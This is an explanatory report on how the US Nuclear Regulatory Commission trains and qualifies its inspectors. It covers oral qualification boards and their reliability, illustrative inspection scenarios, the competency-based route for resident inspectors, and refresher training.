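If a simulator course has a free place in March and the classroom course that normally comes first is full until June, waiting could waste months of a trainee's 24. An experienced engineer might manage the simulator course by reading the classroom material in advance, but a recent graduate might spend the whole course trying to work out what the instruments are for, and take a place that someone else could have used better.

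The order of the journals has become more flexible. Since 2009, the NRC has only recommended that trainees finish the basic journal before taking the general journal's courses on incident investigation and field techniques. It made a similar change to the operations journal in 2016, and a branch chief can now let an experienced trainee start that journal early without referring the decision to headquarters. Starting early saves time for the right trainee, but someone who starts technical work too early may learn how a system operates without understanding what an inspector is supposed to check.

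### Experts who are not inspectors

An inspection sometimes needs knowledge that no inspector on the team has. The NRC lets experts who are not qualified inspectors help under a qualified inspector's guidance, so it can bring in a metallurgist or an electrical engineer for a week without first putting that person through up to two years of training.

For the cracked tube in scenario B, the expert could examine the 2020 data and say whether the signal should have been recognizable as a flaw. The inspector would then decide which requirement applied, whether the licensee had failed to meet it and how serious the failure was. An expert who was right about the flaw might still propose a violation that the NRC could not defend.

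The rule's weakness is that the qualified inspector may not be able to tell whether the expert is right. If the expert says noise in the data made the flaw impossible to see, the inspector may have to accept that, and could then drop the finding. IMC 1245 doesn't specify how closely the inspector must supervise the expert, or what to do when the inspector can't follow the expert's reasoning. A second expert would help, as would asking the first what evidence would change their mind.

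## The oral qualification board

A trainee whose cards are fully signed still has to go before the qualification board. The journals mostly test one subject at a time, with operating limits in one entry and emergencies in another. At a plant, several subjects can come up within ten minutes, and nobody tells the inspector which entry applies. The NRC uses the board to assess how well candidates can combine what they have learned and apply it in the field. Future residents on the competency-based route take a practical assessment instead.

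### Who sits on the board and what they ask

A board has at least three members. The NRC recommends a mix of ranks, from an inspector at the candidate's own level up to a division director. The chair must be at least a branch chief and can't be the candidate's immediate supervisor, who has a stake in the result. The supervisor can still be an ordinary member, and otherwise should watch the board if practical.

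The chair should assign topics to the members in advance, so that their questions cover everything the board has to check. The NRC lists 24 items: four on the law and the agency's processes, ten on regulatory practice and ten on personal effectiveness. A board usually takes about two hours, or five minutes per item, so most questions have to test several items at once. The NRC encourages the members to meet beforehand to plan such questions.

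Members can write new questions or reuse ones from earlier boards. They should ask only a few technical questions, all within the candidate's specialty, and avoid long rounds that test recall. For example, a member could describe a pump with an overheating bearing and ask what the candidate would do, but shouldn't spend ten minutes on the temperature limits of different pumps.

Some items on the list are hard to test by asking, such as whether candidates stay committed to the team's objectives when the team doesn't support their ideas. Almost anyone would say yes. Board members may learn more from how the candidate reacts when one of them disagrees with an answer.

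The NRC also says preparation should include a mock board. Similarly, *American Board of Anesthesiology Mock Standardized Oral Examination Faculty Development Workshop* reports that every US anesthesiology program that answered a survey on the subject gave its trainees mock oral exams. A mock board lets candidates practice thinking aloud in front of senior people, and it can reveal gaps while there is still time to fill them. But if the mock and real boards draw on the same past questions, a candidate may simply remember the answers.

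### An illustrative two-hour board

This illustrative example does not come from an NRC document. The candidate is an operations inspector. The chair is a branch chief from another part of the region, and the other members are a senior resident inspector from a different plant and an engineering inspector who qualified two years ago.

| Minutes | Who leads | Question | What the board checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
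| 0–20 | Chair | A county official asks why the NRC let the plant restart after a leak. What do you say? | Dealings with local government; awareness of public concern; consistency with the agency's position |
| 20–65 | Senior resident | Fuel is dripping from the only emergency generator available. What do you do? | Urgency; limits of authority; admitting not knowing; how the law bears on routine tasks |
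| 65–85 | Engineering inspector | You checked five valve tests and found errors in two. What can you conclude about the other 40? | Generalizing from data; considering all outcomes equally |
| 85–100 | Chair | A worker tells you in private that a colleague falsified a log. What do you do next? | Care with allegations; handling of sensitive information |
| 100–120 | All | Follow-up questions, then private discussion | Anything still unclear |

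These questions mainly test 11 of the 24 items, so the members would have to cover the rest in follow-ups.

In the senior resident's generator scenario, it is Saturday and the candidate is the only NRC person at the plant. The licensee has taken the "A" emergency diesel generator apart for maintenance. The candidate walks past the "B" generator and sees fuel oil dripping from a fitting. A mechanic says the fitting has been dripping for weeks and already has a work order.

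The NRC's operations journal has separate entries on technical specifications, operability and the grading of findings, but here the candidate has to see that all three matter. If the "B" generator can't do its job either, the plant has no working emergency generator, and its operating limits would give the licensee only a short time to restore one before having to shut down the reactor.

A strong candidate first tells the control room about the drip, because it could be a fire hazard as well as a threat to the generator. The candidate then asks the shift manager why the licensee considers the generator operable. They ask whether anyone measured the leak with the engine running, when the fuel pressure is higher, and whether anyone reviewed the work order again before taking the other generator out of service. The candidate admits they don't know how much leakage the licensee's analysis allows,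 and names the documents that should give the figure.

The senior resident then makes the scenario harder by adding that the shift manager says the generator is fine and is too busy to discuss it. A strong candidate calls the branch chief, explains what is known and what is missing, and stays at the plant. The candidate doesn't touch the fitting or tell the operators to shut down. The licensee decides whether its equipment is operable, and the inspector's job is to challenge that decision if the evidence doesn't support it.

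A weak candidate might begin better, by defining operability accurately and giving the correct time limit for losing both generators. But the candidate then tells the shift manager to declare the generator inoperable and start shutting down. When the senior resident asks what happens if the shift manager refuses, the candidate threatens a violation. The candidate hasn't established that the leak matters, has claimed an authority that inspectors don't have, and hasn't called anyone at the NRC.

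The weak candidate could have scored as well as the other in a course on plant systems, or even better. The board would still have to decide whether the bad answer came from nerves or from misunderstanding the job, and a few more questions about authority would probably settle that.

### What the board can recommend

The board writes up its assessment for the head of the regional or headquarters office, and the candidate gets a copy. If the assessment is favorable, the board recommends full qualification, though the candidate may still have a few "look-up items" to complete. The strong candidate above would find out how much leakage the analysis allows, and a board member would check the answer before the board submitted its recommendation.

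If the candidate has weaknesses that need formal remediation, the board describes them in writing and agrees with the supervisor on a date for re-examination. The candidate might spend a month with a senior resident, working through real disagreements about operability. At least one original member must sit on the new board, which concentrates on the earlier weaknesses but can pursue any new ones that appear. A returning member knows what went wrong, which helps, but may also expect the candidate to fail again.

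If the board concludes that remediation wouldn't work, it documents all the deficiencies and recommends against remediation and re-examination. IMC 1245 doesn't explain how to distinguish a weakness that training can fix from one that it can't, and it doesn't limit the number of re-examinations. A region short of inspectors could therefore keep re-examining a poor candidate.

Within 30 days, the chair sends the results to the headquarters branch that oversees the training, usually by email. The message gives the candidate's specialty and any significant weaknesses, but not the candidate's name. If the results suggest a problem with the training itself, the chair should report that within 30 days too. In 2024 the NRC added guidance on when to report such problems.

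For example, if candidates in three regions overstate an inspector's authority, headquarters can see that the journal entry on authority probably needs work. Leaving out candidates' names may also make chairs more frank, although in a small specialty such as cybersecurity, people could easily guess who the candidate was.

The reports are less useful for measuring how strict the boards are. A chair doesn't have to notify headquarters if the only problems were minor look-up items, so the reports alone won't show what share of candidates fail.

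### Certifying examiners by observation

The NRC tests its operator licensing examiners by observing them give an operating test instead of having them go before a board, according to the 2026 examiner journal in the NRC's *Inspection Manual*.

In the 2023 version of the NRC's journal, trainees first go on at least two examination visits, each with a different chief examiner. They watch as many complete tests as they can and try to anticipate when the examiner will need to ask a follow-up question. After each visit, they write their own evaluation of the worst-performing applicant they saw and discuss it with the chief examiner. This is good practice because an examiner's judgment matters most when an applicant performs poorly.

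Trainees then give a test of their own, with administrative topics, a walk-through of the control room and plant, and simulator scenarios. The chief examiner reviews the entire test and steps in if necessary, since the applicant's license depends on a valid result. The chief examiner also gives the trainee feedback on how they ran the test, but must not discuss anything that could bias the trainee's judgment of the applicant. The trainee grades the applicant independently and recommends whether to grant the license.

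The NRC can then compare the trainee's grading with an expert's view of the same performance. A board can't do this, because it only hears what the trainee says they would do. A single test is still thin evidence, because if the applicant performs very well, the trainee has no chance to show that they would fail a weak one.

Inspectors would be harder to certify with an operating test. The test has a planned start and finish, and the examiners know what the applicant should do at each step. An inspection can last weeks, and nobody knows in advance whether there is a defect to find. If the candidate finds nothing, an observer may not be able to tell a good inspection from a poor one. The NRC could plant defects in a simulator or a training workshop, but a candidate who knows there is something to find will look harder than usual.

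The NRC still requires a certified examiner who later wants to qualify as an inspector to pass a board.

### How reliable oral examinations are

Medical researchers have studied similar exams. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in scores come entirely from real differences between candidates. The usual minimum for exams that decide whether someone can practice is 0.8.

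*The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an exam for intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand. Each candidate sees two real patients, with ten minutes to examine each one and another ten to present the findings and answer questions from two examiners. A different pair of examiners marks each case. They have no detailed scoring guide and base the mark on how comfortable they would be leaving the candidate in charge of the unit, which is close to what an NRC board has to decide.

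The study covered 592 of these cases from 2019 to 2022. The two examiners watching the same case agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between a candidate's scores on the two cases was only 0.30, and the exam's overall reliability was 0.42. About 63 percent of the variation in scores came from the cases, which differed in difficulty and suited some candidates better than others. Only 25 percent came from differences in candidates' general ability, and 3.5 percent from some examiners being stricter than others.

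The calculation shows why adding examiners would hardly help. In the units of the study, the variance was 0.65 for candidates, 1.65 for cases, and 0.30 for examiners and other errors combined. Averaging over two cases halves the case variance, and averaging over four scores divides the remaining error by four:

reliability = 0.65 / (0.65 + 1.65/2 + 0.30/4) ≈ 0.42

Hoffman and colleagues used the same method to project the reliability of longer exams.

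| Cases per candidate | One examiner per case | Two examiners per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

These figures may not apply directly to the NRC, because real patients probably vary more in difficulty than scenarios a board writes in advance, and NRC boards recommend an outcome instead of giving a mark. But NRC boards likely have the same problem. Three members who watch a candidate handle one leaking generator may all agree even if the candidate was lucky with the topic. The illustrative board spends 45 of its 120 minutes on that scenario. It would probably learn more about the candidate from three 15-minute scenarios, although each would leave less time for follow-up questions.

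The NRC's rules help a little here, because assigning topics in advance should stop the board members from all asking about the same thing. But the NRC doesn't set a minimum number of scenarios, so a board could cover all 24 items with only a few situations. A candidate could show urgency, tact and respect for the limits of authority in a scenario about a generator, then handle a radiation leak badly.

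#### Agreement between examiners

Examiners don't always agree as closely as they did in intensive care. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of oral exams in medicine and related fields. Agreement between examiners generally ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on measures where 1 is perfect. The intensive care examiners may have agreed more closely partly because they discussed their scores and could change them before recording them.

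The review reports that agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after examiners received training or the exam became more standardized. But *On the same page*, a study of examiners in general practice, found no evidence that feedback on their marking reduced the differences in how strict they were. The examiners were also poor at judging their own strictness, and became worse at it after the feedback. So an NRC manager who has chaired 20 boards may not know that they are stricter than the chair in the next region.

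IMC 1245 doesn't require any training for board members or any comparison of their judgments. The NRC could compare them cheaply by recording a mock board, with the candidate's permission, and asking board members from all four regions what they would recommend. If half would pass the candidate and half would order remediation, the NRC would know that a candidate's result can depend on who sits on the board.

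#### Setting a pass standard

Some of that disagreement may come from not having a written standard. According to *Early validity and reliability evidence for the American Board of Emergency Medicine*, the board's examiners use scoring guides. A panel of practicing emergency physicians helps set the passing score using a version of the Angoff method, in which experts judge how a barely competent candidate would perform. Between 90 and 95 percent of candidates passed each round of the board's online oral exam. In the intensive care exam, candidates passed only 53 percent of the cases.

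A pass rate alone doesn't show whether an exam is too easy, because most candidates should be ready after good training and early screening. It is more useful to know what the examiners agreed to accept. IMC 1245 still lacks the grading criteria that the 2016 review team wanted. For the generator scenario, board members could agree beforehand that a candidate who orders a shutdown needs remediation, but one who forgets the exact time limit only has to look it up.

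#### Impressions and independence

Even with a good standard, examiners can give too much weight to a first or last impression, or let one quality influence how they judge all the others (the halo effect). *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, describes these errors and cites evidence that reliability improves when several examiners judge independently. A confident, likable candidate could benefit from a halo effect at an NRC board, particularly because the board checks for clear communication and diplomacy.

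The NRC's rule on the chair gives the board some independence from the supervisor, but the members are still not independent of each other. They all hear the same answers, and the inspector at the candidate's own level may be reluctant to contradict a division director. Each member could write down a recommendation before the board starts its discussion, which would take about two minutes.

#### Whether the board predicts performance at a plant

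A board could be consistent and still test the wrong thing. In the studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed, the correlations between oral exams and practical or written tests ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. A low correlation might mean that oral exams measure something different and valuable, such as reasoning under pressure, or that some of them mainly measure how well people talk. The evidence is too weak to settle this, because about half the studies had small samples and most had limits that make their results hard to apply elsewhere.

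The review found that pass rates rose from 75 to 100 percent with repeated mock exams, but practice can improve someone's exam technique without making them better at the job.

Like the written scenarios in the operations journal, the board doesn't test whether an inspector would notice a problem. The senior resident tells the candidate about the drip. Adding more scenarios wouldn't help, because each one would also tell the candidate about the defect.

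Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting the cases trainees complete during training as well as those in the final exam. NRC board members could likewise read a few of the candidate's inspection notes and draft findings beforehand, then ask why the candidate chose those samples and what they might have missed. The notes would cover more situations than a two-hour board can, and the candidate would have had to find at least some of the problems they describe.

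## The competency-based route for resident inspectors

The competency-based route, set out in journal C17, took effect on June 18, 2025. Experienced inspectors mentor trainees and judge them on how they do the work, often at a plant. Residents can still qualify through the standard journals, but the agency intends the new route to be the main one.

### Working out what residents do

According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), the job analysis came from two focus groups of high-performing senior residents and recently qualified residents. The groups identified the tasks a resident must do well, which the NRC calls critical tasks, and sorted them into three stages of development. They then compared the result with the older job analyses behind the standard journals to check for gaps.

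It was sensible to include both senior residents, who know what good work looks like, and recently qualified inspectors, who remember what was hard to learn. But a group of successful residents would leave out anything they all overlook. The job has also changed since then, because in 2026 the commissioners gave residents some of the specialists' work.

C17 has 31 critical tasks, which contain about 140 smaller activities. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) estimates how long the first two phases take.

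| Phase | Tasks | Activities | Expected time | Typical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental | 6 | 16 | A few weeks | Getting access to a plant, fitting protective equipment |
| Basic | 10 | 36 | Several months | Reading operators' logs, inspecting under observation |
| Apprentice | 15 | 88 | No estimate | Following up problems, writing up findings |

Some tasks return in a harder form in each phase. One is receiving an allegation, a report of possible wrongdoing or a safety problem. In the fundamental phase, a colleague stages an allegation, and the trainee has to recognize it and know when to call in someone more experienced. In the basic phase, the trainee also explains to the person making the allegation what will happen next and how the NRC will protect their identity. Apprentices have to recognize when an allegation suggests that workers at the plant are afraid to raise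 concerns.

Trainees normally take the phases in order, but they don't have to. For example, a trainee in the basic phase who visits a plant while workers are moving fuel can complete the apprentice activity on fuel movement during that visit, if the mentor thinks the trainee is capable. On the standard route, a trainee needs permission from headquarters to take a course out of order.

### One task, from practice to assessment

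In one basic-phase task, trainees learn to carry out the baseline inspections that every plant receives. They first accompany a qualified inspector on a routine inspection and discuss it with the inspector. Next, they prepare an inspection by working out which documents to read and which of the licensee's staff to talk to. They then complete samples under two or three inspection procedures while a qualified inspector or mentor watches.

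The task also requires trainees to look beyond the list, spot irregular equipment in the area they are inspecting, raise possible defects with the mentor and suggest how to follow them up. Neither the written scenarios in the operations journal nor the oral board tests this.

The NRC doesn't prescribe how much a trainee should practice. When trainees believe they can do a task alone, they ask a mentor to assess them. The mentor watches, marks each requirement "met standards" or "not ready yet", and records in an online system what they saw and why it did or didn't meet the standard.

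In an invented example, a trainee is checking that the valves in a cooling system are in the right positions. The trainee brings the correct drawings and checks every valve accurately, but walks past a scaffold pole resting against an instrument line. The mentor marks the preparation "met standards" and the observation of the area "not ready yet", and writes that the trainee looked only at the valves on the drawing, so the trainee knows what to practice before asking to be assessed again.

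Unlike a signature card, these notes let a supervisor connect small weaknesses that different mentors saw and let a manager check whether the reasons given support the mark.

The assessment still depends on what is wrong that day. If nothing is wrong, the mentor learns little about whether the trainee would notice a defect, but may mark the requirement as met anyway. In the apprentice phase, trainees can use historical examples for the task on identifying problems, which makes the task easier to arrange but brings back the weakness of the written scenarios. Many of the standards are also vague. Trainees must ask "good questions" and respond "appropriately", and the mentor has to decide what that means.

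### Assessing readiness for a plant

At the end of the basic phase, the trainee's branch chief or a qualified stand-in conducts a site readiness assessment to decide whether the trainee is ready for a posting. The assessor can ask any question about the job but should base the decision on watching the trainee work, in real or simulated situations.

The route has eight standards. The trainee leads a tour of the plant, points out the equipment that matters for safety and finds the important instruments in the control room. They read the licensee's documents, attend its meetings, identify what needs follow-up and name the person they would contact about each item. They also prepare and carry out an inspection. Other standards cover dealing with the licensee's managers, taking allegations, and responding to signs of wrongdoing by the licensee's staff or misconduct by NRC employees.

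A trainee who passes can move to a plant as an apprentice resident inspector. The senior resident there teaches the harder parts of the job while the apprentice does the routine work. The NRC defines an apprentice as someone who can do a resident's basic tasks independently, but its overview of the route describes limited inspection work under detailed supervision.

In the overview's examples, trainees at this level should be able to walk through the control room, respond to events and choose what to inspect on their own, but they need supervision to process allegations and possible violations. Supervision protects the licensee from a badly argued violation, because someone more experienced will read it first. It does less to protect against a missed defect, because a supervisor can't review what the trainee never noticed or wrote down.

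The branch chief also has a conflict of interest, because this assessment decides whether the trainee can fill an empty post. The rules already allow a stand-in, and using one from another branch would help.

### The final practical assessment

The final assessment has 13 standards in four parts:

- **Following up a problem.** The candidate decides how serious a problem is and explains the enforcement process.
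- **Responding to an emergency.** The candidate works through a simulated event at a plant.
- **Receiving an allegation.** The candidate takes down the details and explains what the NRC will do with them.
- **Ethics and wrongdoing.** The candidate responds to signs of misconduct and discusses at least one ethical dilemma.

At least three assessors take part, and all should be current or former power reactor inspectors. The rules on who can be chair are much the same as for an oral board. The assessment usually takes two to three hours in total, but the NRC can split it between days and assessors. The emergency part can take place during the simulator training in a reactor course.

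For the parts that involve a presentation or discussion, candidates receive their scenarios and the necessary documents 30 to 45 days ahead. They research the problem, decide what to do about it and prepare to present the result. The assessors get the same material two weeks ahead so they can plan their questions.

This is closer to real work than an oral board is, because inspectors usually have time to look up a requirement before they write a violation. But a candidate also has a month to ask colleagues for the answer. Under one standard, assessors partly address this by changing some of the facts and asking how the result would change. For example, if a candidate rated a failed pump as Green because a second pump was available, an assessor could say that the second pump was out for maintenance that week. A candidate who had borrowed the answer would probably struggle to explain what difference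 that makes.

Each assessor judges the candidate against the standards and writes down the result before the group discusses it. This lets the assessors judge independently of each other, a safeguard that standard boards lack. But the candidate's supervisor, who has the most interest in the result, may attend the discussion and offer information, and so can still influence the recommendation.

If the candidate meets all the standards, the board recommends full qualification. Otherwise, it identifies which parts need work, and the candidate continues as an apprentice. The candidate repeats only those parts, once the candidate, supervisor or mentor thinks the candidate is ready. After a second failure, the NRC's only instruction is to contact the office's human resources representative for guidance. A standard board can recommend that a candidate not try again, but this route has no similar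 rule, so an apprentice who has failed twice could stay at a plant for months while managers decide what to do.

### A simulated emergency

This invented scenario uses the standards for the emergency part. A storm cuts off a plant's outside power and the reactor shuts down automatically. Only one of its two emergency diesel generators starts. Under this plant's emergency plan, losing outside power for 15 minutes is an "unusual event", the lowest of four emergency levels. Being down to one power source for 15 minutes is an "alert", the next level up. After 16 minutes, the shift manager declares an unusual event.

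The candidate goes to the control room, finds out what has happened without distracting the operators, and calls the NRC's headquarters operations officer. A trained colleague can play the officer if the real one isn't available. The caller has to describe the event, the state of the plant, the emergency level and what the operators are doing. Managers at headquarters will use this to decide how the agency should respond, so the caller should not go into detail about things like the generator's starting system.

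The candidate also has to check the licensee's decisions. A strong candidate sees that only one power source is left, compares that with the emergency plan and asks the shift manager why the plant isn't at the alert level. The candidate then tells headquarters that the declared level may be wrong. A weaker candidate might make a clear, calm call to headquarters but repeat the shift manager's declared level without checking it.

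Afterwards, the candidate summarizes the event aloud, including its cause, what the licensee and the NRC did, how well the licensee responded, and what the NRC should do next. The assessors ask what would raise the emergency level further and when the licensee would have to recommend measures to protect the public.

The weaker candidate would meet the standard on communication but fail the one on assessing the licensee's performance. Candidates must meet every standard, so that person would go back for more practice. On an oral board, a question about the emergency level would already have pointed to the problem.

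### What the pilot found

The NRC's *Human Capital Operating Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2026 mentions a pilot of a more competency-based version of one technical qualification program. The plan doesn't name the program, but it was probably the one for resident inspectors. The agency expected the change to make trainees competent sooner.

On June 17, 2025, the day before the new route took effect, NRC training manager Jeff Griffis told the commissioners that the pilot had cut the average time to basic qualification by 24 percent, or about 1.7 months. That implies a drop from roughly seven months to a little under five and a half. Griffis attributed this to trainees spending more time in plants and on the job. He also said the approach can be especially fast for people from other NRC positions or from industry. The agency had since enrolled 20 new residents.

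At that briefing, the NRC didn't say how many people took part in the pilot, how it chose them, or whom it compared them with. It also didn't say how long full qualification took, so the results don't show whether the new route produces fully qualified residents sooner. If the pilot's participants were more experienced than usual, they might have been quicker on either route.

The standard basic stage includes 14 courses, while C17 requires only a self-study course on plant access before the apprentice phase. If the pilot worked much like C17, some of the 1.7 months may be time that trainees no longer spent on courses. That's a real saving if they didn't need the courses, but it doesn't show that they learned faster.

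The NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2025), the slides from the same meeting, went much further, with one slide claiming that trainees on the new route are as capable at basic qualification as traditional inspectors are at full qualification. The slides don't explain how anyone measured this. The claim also seems to conflict with the NRC's own rule that these trainees need supervision to process violations, which fully qualified inspectors do independently.

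The NRC could test the claim by giving both groups the same simulated problems and having assessors grade the responses without knowing which route each person took. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) didn't look at this question. It came out three months after the new route took effect, but its sample of 148 consisted of headquarters staff and security risk analysts.

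### Comparison with the standard route

The table compares C17 with the standard route for operations inspectors, which residents can also take.

| | Standard route | Competency-based route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required courses | 24 | Four, counting the full series on one reactor type as one |
| Evidence of competence | Course exams and signatures for 55 activities, many based on discussion | Mentors' written observations on 31 tasks |
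| Final test | Oral board of about two hours | Practical assessment of two to three hours, with some scenarios given in advance |
| Time to basic level | About seven months, judging by the pilot figures | About five and a half months in the pilot |
| Limit for full qualification | 24 months | 24 months |
| Demands on staff | Instructors teach more courses; supervisors or colleagues discuss and sign off activities | Mentors teach, travel to plants, watch trainees work and write up what they saw |

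The best argument for the new route is that someone watches the trainee do the work. A trainee whom mentors have watched on 31 tasks, in many situations, is also less likely than a board candidate to qualify by happening to get a familiar topic. But the final board is supposed to judge only the performance it sees, so the earlier observations matter mainly because the supervisor uses them to decide when the candidate is ready.

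The flexible pace suits experienced people. A former reactor operator can ask for an assessment of the control room tasks almost immediately, instead of seeking credit for an old job. This advantage may shrink as the standard route becomes more flexible. By June 2025, the NRC had added exams to 23 online courses so that staff who already know the material can skip the course. For Power Plant Engineering, a two-hour exam can replace 72 hours of study.

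#### Finding enough mentors

The new route needs a lot of time from the NRC's best inspectors. Each trainee has about 140 activities to be judged on, so the 20 residents enrolled by June 2025 would need around 2,800 judgments, although a mentor can make several in one visit. Mentors should also travel with trainees to plants, so that the trainees don't get in the way of the residents who work there.

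Regional managers have to provide enough mentors and give them time away from inspections. That could be difficult, because the NRC has few residents and in June 2025 expected to lose 291 staff of all kinds that fiscal year. If mentors are scarce, trainees will either wait for assessments, which would cancel out the time saved, or get rushed ones.

#### Keeping mentors consistent

Mentors should be highly skilled inspectors who want to help others develop, but C17 doesn't require them to take any training in how to assess people. The online system's notes for each task, which include teaching ideas and guidance on assessment, should help. The same mentor can teach a trainee and then assess them, and may be reluctant to conclude that their own teaching hasn't worked. A trainee with a choice of mentors might also pick the more lenient one.

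The NRC could use the written records to look for this with little effort. It could compare how often each mentor marks trainees "not ready yet" and have a second mentor repeat some of the assessments. A mentor who has never failed anyone may have had excellent trainees, but their assessments would be worth checking.

#### Gaps in theory

Trainees still have to take the full series of courses on one reactor type, a workshop on finding root causes, and a course on risk assessment. They can miss other subjects if none of their tasks requires them. A supervisor or mentor can require a course to fill a gap in a trainee's knowledge, but only if they notice the gap.

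For example, a trainee could enter and leave radiation areas correctly on every visit without understanding how a licensee estimates the dose from radioactive dust a worker has inhaled. At Palisades, it took specialists to find that the licensee had not assessed some of those doses. Refueling shutdowns are another likely gap. C17 lists 14 activities for them, but trainees only have to do those that are practical, and a plant may not refuel while a trainee is there. That trainee could become fully qualified without seeing a refueling, and then have to inspect the first one they see.

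## Keeping, changing and losing a qualification

Inspectors have to keep training for as long as they inspect, and the NRC distinguishes two kinds of training. Refresher training reviews what inspectors learned before they qualified, such as how an emergency cooling system works, with emphasis on important tasks that are difficult and rarely come up. Continuing training covers subjects in more depth and teaches inspectors about program changes, such as new grading rules, and lessons from recent events.

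The NRC's rules for maintaining a qualification combine fixed deadlines for refresher training with training the agency orders when it sees a need, because it can't predict when an accident will reveal something new. Most of these rules are in Appendix D1 of IMC 1245, *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025).

### The three-year cycle

Most refresher deadlines fall at the end of a calendar year. An inspector who qualified in May 2024 must complete the first set of refreshers by the end of 2027 and the second by the end of 2030. Year-end deadlines make it easier to fit courses around inspections, but they also seem to let an inspector take one refresher in early 2025 and the next in late 2030, almost six years later. The NRC accepts that some gaps will exceed three years. It relies on supervisors, who have to observe their inspectors in the field, to notice anyone who needs help sooner.

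An operations inspector has to complete the following training. The requirements for residents who qualified through the competency-based route are the same.

| Training | When |
| --- | --- |
| Refresher on the Reactor Oversight Process | Every year |
| Review of reactor technology and a simulator refresher, at least 72 hours in total | Every three-year cycle |
| Site access training | Every five years |
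| Courses on evaluating root cause reports and on risk assessment | Once, by the end of the third calendar year after qualifying |
| Courses on the reactor type at a new site | Within 24 months of assignment |

The 72 hours work out to about three working days a year, and inspectors must spend at least half of that time in the simulator. With permission, they can replace the technology review with another course of similar length, such as one on diesel generators. The NRC added this option in December 2020. A few years earlier, the review team whose work McCree reported had recommended letting inspectors earn refresher credit from a list of courses.

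A resident inspector whose plant has had generator trouble could find a diesel course more useful than a general review. But the NRC designed the general review partly to fill gaps it had found in inspectors' knowledge, and people don't always know what they have forgotten. Inspectors who choose another course must therefore still study the plant's design basis and the regulation governing which changes a licensee can make without asking the NRC first. The NRC added both subjects after problems at the Fort Calhoun and San Onofre plants.

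Some specialties have looser requirements. Health physics inspectors need 36 hours of training per cycle, which can include conferences and webinars. Emergency preparedness inspectors must repeat earlier courses or take refreshers, but Appendix D1 doesn't specify how many hours or how often. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* recommended updating the refresher rules for cybersecurity inspectors, and the NRC agreed in July 2026 to do so.

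Operator licensing examiners must also give at least one complete operating test every calendar year to show that they can still do the job. An examiner who misses a year has to give one while a chief examiner assesses them. The NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2017) had a similar rule for reactor security inspectors, who had to take part in a baseline inspection at least every three years, but the 2025 version doesn't include it. Such a rule would make little difference to a resident, who inspects almost every day, but more to someone at headquarters who attends the courses and rarely visits a plant.

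### Choosing the annual topics

Each spring, the NRC's reactor oversight division asks for ideas for that year's refresher on the Reactor Oversight Process, and inspectors can contribute. The steering group of senior managers then chooses the topics, timing and format, which can range from a seminar to a document that inspectors read and sign. A technical branch at headquarters prepares the material.

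The NRC introduced this annual refresher in 2004, after Davis-Besse, partly so that inspectors would apply the oversight process consistently. The regions still diverged later in how many Green findings they issued. The format of the training may matter here, because inspectors who each read and sign the same document may miss disagreements about borderline cases that a seminar discussion could reveal.

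### Training after a change or an event

If a change to the inspection program calls for training, every qualified inspector who will use the changed procedure has to complete that training. The notice announcing a change has a line about training. For example, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) revised five documents in May, including the procedure for checking whether equipment is operable. It referred readers to the documents' history tables for any specific training and said the rest required none.

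Even a short change can alter how an inspector grades a finding. In August 2026, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) revised the grading of findings about workers' radiation exposure. Previously, if a licensee's ability to assess a dose was compromised, that could raise a finding above Green. Now it only indicates that the problem is more than minor. A health physicist who missed the change might propose a White finding that the rules no longer support. Such cases do arise, as one of the Palisades findings concerned internal doses that the licensee hadn't assessed.

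A temporary instruction directs inspectors to look into one particular issue, and they may need special training before they start. NRC (2026) lists one that the agency revised on August 28, about "open phase" faults, in which a plant loses one of the three phases of its electricity supply. Inspectors may use such training only once, so teaching it shortly before the inspection makes more sense than adding it to everyone's journal.

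The NRC also reviews recent events to find lessons for inspectors. After Davis-Besse, a task force recommended training on keeping a questioning attitude and recognizing signs of leaking reactor coolant. The NRC's *Status of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2008) describes the response. The agency produced an online course on the *Columbia* accident and a module on corrosion, with photographs of the damaged reactor lid. Existing inspectors had to complete both, and the NRC added them to the journals for future trainees.

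Training both groups gave experienced inspectors the same lesson that every newcomer would learn. The NRC concluded that it had implemented the training successfully, partly because the regions had documented that everyone completed it. Completion records are weaker evidence than a comparison of what inspectors noticed at plants before and after the course.

### Who is exempt from new requirements

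When the NRC adds a course that inspectors must take after qualifying, people who have already qualified usually don't have to take it. On December 1, 2023, the course on root cause reports became mandatory for new inspectors in health physics, security, emergency preparedness and fire protection. A fire protection inspector who qualified in November 2023 doesn't have to take it, but one who qualified in January 2024 must take it by the end of 2027.

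The exemption saves retraining and may make the NRC more willing to improve the requirements. Some experienced inspectors will have learned the material on the job, and the NRC encourages the rest to consider taking the course.

The exemption never expires, so there is a risk that someone who qualified in November 2023 will still be inspecting in 2043 without having taken the course. A short test on the material would show which exempt inspectors need the course.

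The exemption doesn't cover refreshers or training on changed procedures. In 2020, for example, the NRC began requiring reactor engineering inspectors to take the technology review every cycle. Because the review was a refresher, the requirement applied to inspectors who had qualified years earlier. Inspectors who add a second specialty must also meet the requirements in force for it when they qualify.

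### Moving to another specialty

A fully qualified inspector who permanently changes specialty has two years to meet the new requirements. An operations inspector who moves to fire protection, for example, gets credit for any training the two specialties share and completes the rest of the fire protection journal. The division director then certifies the change, usually without a second qualification board. An inspector can hold several specialties but must keep all of them current.

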